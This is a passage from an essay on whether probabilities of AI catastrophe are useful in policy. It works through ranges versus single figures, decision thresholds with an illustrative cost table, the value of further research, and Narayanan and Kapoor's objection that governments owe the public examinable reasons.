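The range can be more misleading than the single figure, though it looks more modest. If Mara gave the optimistic theory 80% of the weight, she could still say "between 2% and 28%", though her credence would be only 7.2%. An official who needed a single number and took the midpoint would use 15%, about twice her credence. Some listeners may also mistake the range for a margin of error, like an opinion poll's, and think she had collected data.

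The fourth version is the most informative and the clumsiest. Headline writers will keep "15%" and drop the rest. Even listeners who hear the whole sentence may assume that Mara is an expert, as the man in the pub did about the speaker who said 12.4%. The additional figures may strengthen that impression, although they come from the same judgement as the first. Lewis's proposal works best among people who will use the number and can ask Mara how she reached it, such as analysts and grant-makers.

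Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish the probability of an event from the confidence that people should have in that probability. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. The last is close to Lewis's resilience, and the other two can vary independently of it. For example, two experts might have resilient estimates of 0.1% and 20%, so the range of reasonable opinion would be wide even though neither expects to change their estimate.

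Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and judge that AI forecasts do badly on the first two parts. That seems fair for extinction by 2100. Doing badly on those parts is a reason to state low confidence beside the figure, but not to change the figure.

### When 2% and 15% lead to the same choice

Decision-makers usually need to know only whether the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is above or below the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. If a policy costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the risk of a loss *L*, its expected benefit is *p* × *f* × *L*, so it is worth adopting when *p* is greater than *C*/(*fL*).

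If a catastrophe kills 800 million people, roughly LEAP's threshold, and each death counts as a loss of $1 million to keep the arithmetic easy, the total loss is $800 trillion. A policy that removes one hundredth of the risk then has an expected benefit of *p* × $8 trillion. The table compares two such policies, with invented costs of $50 billion and $500 billion.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit | $50 billion policy | $500 billion policy |
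|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $24 billion | reject | reject |
| 2% | $160 billion | adopt | reject |
| 15% | $1.2 trillion | adopt | adopt |
| 17% | $1.36 trillion | adopt | adopt |

The cheaper policy is worthwhile at any probability above 0.625%, so people who say 2% and people who say 15% can both support it. The expensive one is worthwhile only above 6.25%, so the first group should oppose it and the second should support it. The difference between 15% and 17% would matter only for a policy costing between $1.2 trillion and $1.36 trillion.

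The probability is only one of the uncertain inputs. If the policies removed a thousandth of the risk, both thresholds would be ten times higher. The 15% camp would then accept the $50 billion policy and the 2% camp would reject it, while both would reject the $500 billion one. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that policymakers need to know what difference a measure would make, which they can't learn from a p(doom).

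Mara and Omar should both adopt the expensive policy, since at 15% its expected benefit exceeds its cost by $700 billion. But Mara should first ask whether research could show which of her theories is true. If it pointed to 28%, she would adopt the policy and expect to gain $1.74 trillion. If it pointed to 2%, she would reject the policy and avoid an expected loss of $340 billion. Choosing after the research is worth $870 billion on average, $170 billion more than choosing now. She should be willing to pay up to that difference for a quick and conclusive answer, while Omar should pay nothing. An official who hears only "15%" from each can't know that research would help only Mara.

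For someone with the same range but no weights, the choice depends on the decision rule. If the rule lets them act on any figure in the range, they may adopt or reject the expensive policy. If the rule is maximin, they must adopt it, because the worst prospect under either choice is at the 28% end, where the policy's benefits exceed its cost. They then act on the highest figure they consider reasonable, even though they declined to name a single number.

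These calculations assume that the options and consequences are clear enough to put numbers on. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on reasoning in effective altruism, casts doubt on that assumption for AI with a poker analogy. A player who knows the game does well to calculate the odds of an opponent's hand, but someone who has never heard of playing cards should start by asking what the game is.

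Long-range forecasts would deserve more trust, according to the essay, if forecasters did well on near-term questions, if researchers understood why, and if they had reason to think the same causes would govern the distant events. For AI catastrophe, the 2022 tournament supplied at best part of this. Even a careful estimate may consider the wrong possibilities if it ignores Grossi's unknown routes to survival. Research into those unknowns is a good use of government money, but a government deciding whether to fund safety tests will have to make some decisions before that research is finished.

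### Reasons that the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy even when the arithmetic is sound. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, unlike a tipster at the Kentucky Derby, whose tip they can ignore. In their view, it shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". For example, if a government banned the open release of AI models, the people and companies hurt by the ban could reasonably ask for a justification, and an expert's estimate of 10% wouldn't provide one.

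This objection would apply to a perfectly calibrated forecaster who couldn't explain the forecast. It would apply equally to a forecaster who said "a serious risk" but couldn't explain why, so rounding the figure or putting it into words wouldn't answer the objection. The way to answer it is to publish the reasons, as Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. They don't object to forecasts about AI in research or in private companies' decisions.

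Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about people multiplying a probability by an enormous loss. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Some people also count everyone who might have lived in the future, so that almost any chance of extinction outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

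The worry is justified, but it has little to do with false precision. If the loss in the earlier example were a million times larger, the threshold for the expensive policy would fall from 6.25% to 0.00000625%. Someone who put the probability at 15%, 2% or even 0.0001% would have to adopt it. The decision would then depend almost entirely on the value placed on future people, and a better forecast of AI catastrophe would hardly ever change it. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has to question how enormous losses count in the calculation.

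Narayanan and Kapoor would instead have governments choose policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. That works for the undemanding measures both camps already support, but it lets sceptics block more burdensome ones, including those that would be worthwhile if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom must carry the burden of proof. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI would increase it.

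An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, made a similar reply, arguing that claims that a risk is negligible, or that a policy suits a range of estimates, already contain probabilities, and that readers may fairly ask what range is meant. The employee also defended numbers as a way to follow a changing situation. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators said that an attack was unlikely and President Biden called it a distinct possibility. Readers of Metaculus could see the forecast probability of an invasion in 2022 or earlier rise from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February.

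The example is less helpful for AI catastrophe, because people had seen wars begin before and the question was settled within weeks. The people who have to pay for a policy also can't learn from a rising number alone why it rose. The reply is more persuasive when it argues that numbers help people find mistakes, and its own example contains one. In that example, a person puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack occurred. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would justify an estimate of one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's total. Nobody could have caught the inconsistency if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

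The reply also concedes that the exact distribution of people's p(dooms) matters less than which risks a government would find unacceptable and which events would warn of them. The host of an online debate show about AI doom claims even less for the numbers. In his experience, asking guests for their p(doom) yields about one bit of useful information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. It tells him whether they are between 10% and 90% or very confident one way or the other. He thinks arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time, but more than a third of his guests don't accept that the answer lies between 10% and 90%. He recalls a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who said more than 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who said less than 0.1%. Once they had given their numbers, he found their disagreement about policy much easier to understand.

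One bit is enough to separate Lina Khan's 15% from LEAP's 2%, which fall on opposite sides of 10%. Whether it is enough for a decision depends on the decision's threshold. It is nearly enough for the $500 billion policy, which has a threshold of 6.25%. It is not enough for the $50 billion policy, because the host's question puts 2% and 0.1% in the same group, and only 2% is high enough to justify the cost.
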